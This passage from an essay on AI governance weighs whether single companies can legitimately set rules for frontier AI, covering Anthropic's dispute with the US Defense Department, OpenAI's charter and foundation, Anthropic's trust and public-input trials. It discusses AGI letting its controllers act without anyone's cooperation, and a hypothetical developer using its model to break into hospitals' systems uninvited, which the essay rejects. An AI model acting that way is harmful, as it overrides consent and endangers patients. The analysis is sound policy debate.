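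### The case against one company deciding

The most basic objection is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this principle to AI and warns that without public participation, AI governance could become "an unaccountable domain controlled by elites". Taken literally, the principle is too broad, since a new bakery affects its neighbours but they don't get a vote on what it sells. The principle is much stronger when the possible harm is severe, hard to reverse and impossible to avoid. Frontier AI may well meet all three conditions, since someone who has never used a chatbot can still lose their medical records to an AI agent.

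A company also answers to its owners and to the country where it is based. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use its model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Abiri (2026) notes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that no American company had received this label before, and that the US military reportedly went on using Claude in its strikes on Iran.

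Abiri gives Anthropic credit for resisting, but argues that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He is right that legislatures should settle the question. Still, refusing to sell a service is different from ruling over others, and until a legislature acts, a company that can say no is a useful check on the state. Other countries have more cause to worry about how hard a government can press a company on its own soil. They have little reason to trust global rules written by a company that can be pressed this way.

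If one company sets the rules for everyone, its mistakes can also affect everyone. Suppose a safety test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If a regulator runs three independent tests on each model, the chance that all three miss the flaw is 0.8%. If every regulator uses only one company's test, the chance stays at 20%. Real tests would not be fully independent, so running several would help less than this, but relying on one company's test loses the benefit entirely.

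#### Control of AGI as a source of power

Leaders have always depended on people who can refuse to help them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Whether or not the employees were right, they had power because OpenAI couldn't run without them.

If AGI could do most of the work of a company's employees, their threat to leave would lose much of its force. Civil servants and soldiers would lose leverage in the same way. Whoever controlled the strongest systems could then do far more without anyone's cooperation, and a company that began as a well-meaning leader might end up with power that nobody could take back. This argument gets stronger as the company's lead grows, because rivals with similar systems might otherwise keep it in check.

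Anthropic has tried to build a safeguard into its model, Claude. In the 79-page "constitution" for Claude that it published in January 2026, it wrote that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request. But Anthropic trains Claude on this document and can change it. It also says that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution, and it has confirmed that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. The safeguard might therefore stop a rogue executive but would do little if the company decided to remove it.

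### What gives a body the right to make rules

Legitimacy is the right, not just the power, to make rules for others. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue that an institution can lack this right even if it is widely accepted as legitimate or serves someone's interests. They also argue that an institution can have the right to rule without being fully just, since people disagree about justice and need working institutions in the meantime.

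People have a moral reason to follow a legitimate institution's rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they disagree with a particular rule. That is a lot for a company to claim. A rival might adopt Anthropic's waiting period because it is a good idea, but it has no further reason to comply just because Anthropic thought of it.

Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that the consent of states is enough, partly because many states are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights. They also think it unrealistic to demand the kind of democracy from a global institution that people expect from a state. Their own standard falls between the two. It asks for:

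- the continuing consent of democratic states;
- respect for basic human rights;
- benefits that people could not get from another feasible arrangement;
- integrity, meaning that the institution's conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals;
- enough openness for outsiders to judge its performance and to challenge its goals as well as its results.

They designed the standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, so it does not fit companies exactly. Keohane later adapted it to settings that lack both a strong government and a real democratic public, a description that also fits global AI policy. The table leaves out human rights because any of the four bodies could respect or violate them.

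| Who makes the rule | Whose consent it has | What it offers that others can't | Does it keep to its own rules? | Can outsiders check and challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its owners, and to some extent its staff and customers | Speed and inside knowledge | It can rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge | Mostly only as far as it allows |
| A group of companies | Its members | Quick warnings about shared flaws | Hard to tell when the rules are vague | Outsiders have no vote |
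| One democratic government | Its own voters, but not people abroad | The power to compel companies at home | Courts and voters can punish it if it doesn't | Yes, except where it keeps its tests secret |
| An intergovernmental body | Its member states, including undemocratic ones | Rules that cover rivals in several countries | Often not when a powerful member objects | Mainly through governments, many of which lack experts |

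A single company does worst on consent and openness, and adding more companies barely helps because they share many interests. A democratic government has a strong claim to regulate companies on its territory but a weak claim to decide what risks people in other countries should bear. An intergovernmental body could fill that gap, but none yet has the power to.

Newer work on AI reaches similar conclusions about companies. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that private rule-setting can amount to exercising public authority without the public's authorisation. It recommends binding legal limits on companies' rulebooks and ways for affected people to contest them. Abiri distinguishes transparency from legitimacy. Anthropic was very open about the values it wants Claude to have, but people in the dozens of countries where Claude is used did not choose those values.

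The usual defence is that someone has to choose the rules, and Anthropic has at least done so thoughtfully. This is reasonable for a product that people can stop using, but much weaker for a system that decides who gets a loan or could attack people who never used it.

The companies often agree with their critics about this. In June 2026, OpenAI said that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the meantime, the companies have proposed several remedies.

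### OpenAI's charter and foundation

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise is unusual and, if OpenAI kept it, would remove one competitor from the most dangerous stage of a race to build AGI.

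But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close that rival was to AGI, so the rival can't rely on the clause when deciding how fast to go. The clause could also concentrate power, because two leading developers would become one project. This is in tension with OpenAI's statement of November 2026, which favours an industry in which "many companies can succeed" over a race with a sole winner.

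OpenAI also has a non-profit foundation that oversees its business. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the business's directors, along with a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions, including a requirement that directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits on safety and security matters. Unlike voluntary promises, these conditions give public officials some power over OpenAI.

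The foundation is less independent of the company it is supposed to restrain than it sounds. Nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start, and the foundation's wealth rises and falls with the company's value. Altman's return in 2023 also showed that a non-profit board can have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive but be unable to prevent their reinstatement.

### Anthropic's trust after the stock listing

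Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust's design lets them choose a majority of Anthropic's board. Directors chosen this way can approve a costly delay with less fear that shareholders will vote them out.

The stock listing makes that protection more important but also harder to maintain. Anthropic reached a valuation of $2 trillion on its first day of trading and lost about a third of that before the end of the month. A falling share price makes employees poorer and new money more expensive to raise, whoever appoints the board. In 2023 Anthropic also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. If that rule survived the listing, shareholders who lose patience with the trust could still change it.

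Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must weigh the public benefit against shareholders' profits. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for failing to do so. Someone whose hospital lost its data to an AI agent could sue for damages but could not enforce the company's duty to the public.

The trust therefore addresses only one of the objections to a company's leadership, that the company answers to its owners. Unelected trustees are not a substitute for the consent of the people affected. They also aren't required to make the company keep its promises, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge with the trust already in place.

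### Asking the public

Companies have also tried asking people what they want. In May 2023, OpenAI wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", and admitted it did not know how. Three days later it offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winners tried methods such as small video discussions with an AI moderator.

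OpenAI reported in January 2024 that people's views often changed, that it was hard to reach those without good internet access, and that a single agreed answer could hide disagreement. It set up a team to continue the work. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It changed some passages in response and rejected other suggestions. The participants could influence the wording but could not require changes, and the trials did not cover whether to build a more capable model or when to release it.

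In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran a similar trial called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative by age, gender, income and location, proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with another trained on Anthropic's.

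The two sets of principles overlapped by about 50%. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

Abiri describes the overlap as 50% divergence and says Anthropic's later constitution ignores the experiment. Both criticisms are a bit too strong. Two lists can differ without contradicting each other, because each covers subjects the other leaves out. Anthropic also took a principle on disability rights from the trial and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. But this is a small result, and Abiri is right that the 79-page constitution of 2026 does not mention the experiment.

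Only Americans took part, although the outcome also affects people in other countries. A fairer trial would recruit people from many countries, let an outside body choose the questions, and require the company to publish its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. It would be even more useful if participants could discuss when to slow AI development, which matters more than a chatbot's tone.

### A hard case

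Suppose one developer is six months ahead of everyone else. It discovers that its unreleased model can break into most hospital networks, and it expects rivals' models to have the same ability when they catch up. It wants a law requiring every developer to test for this ability and hold back models that have it. Congress would need at least a year to pass one, but rivals could catch up in six months. Amodei compares this kind of mismatch to hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

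The table compares three views. The *leadership view* accepts the case for a company going first. The *legitimacy view* applies Buchanan and Keohane's standard. The *participation view*, which Abiri shares, is that only public institutions can authorise rules for AI.

| What the developer might do | Leadership view | Legitimacy view | Participation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back the model and warn hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
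| Give governments and rivals its evidence and its test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft a law and campaign for it | Yes | Yes, if others can check the evidence | Yes, if the people affected also get a hearing |
| Agree with rivals to follow the rule until a law passes | Yes | For a limited time, with outside oversight | Only if a public body approves it |
| Cut off customers who also use untested rival models | Perhaps | No, unless a public authority supervises it | No |
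| Train a stronger model to stay ahead of careless rivals | Yes, if it spends part of its lead on safety | Only with outside checks that it can't cancel | No, unless a public body allows it |
| Use the model to repair hospitals' systems without asking | No, except perhaps in an extreme emergency | No | No |

All three views allow the developer to do quite a lot right away. It can warn the hospitals, which need the warning most, without waiting for a vote. It should share the test carefully, because a detailed account of how the model breaks in would also help attackers.

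An agreement with rivals is harder to judge. It can be acceptable under the legitimacy view because the alternative may be no rule at all for a year, so the benefit is large and the lack of consent is easier to excuse. That excuse gets weaker every month, so the agreement should expire on a fixed date whether or not Congress has acted. The companies would also have to avoid violating antitrust law.

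A developer that secretly repairs hospitals' computers might crash a system that keeps patients alive, and the hospital wouldn't know whom to call. The developer would also be giving itself the power to break into other people's computers for their own good, which most police forces don't have. This is still the most tempting of the forbidden options, because it could save lives.

The views differ most over training the stronger model. A supporter of the leadership view would argue, much as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause pledge, that less careful rivals would carry on anyway. That may be true, but every developer, including OpenAI, Google and a Chinese laboratory, could believe that it is the careful one and that the others are dangerous. A company that claims the right to continue for this reason should ask whether it would accept the same claim from the rival it trusts least. If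 it wouldn't, it needs an outsider to confirm that it is different, and that outsider must be able to tell it to stop.
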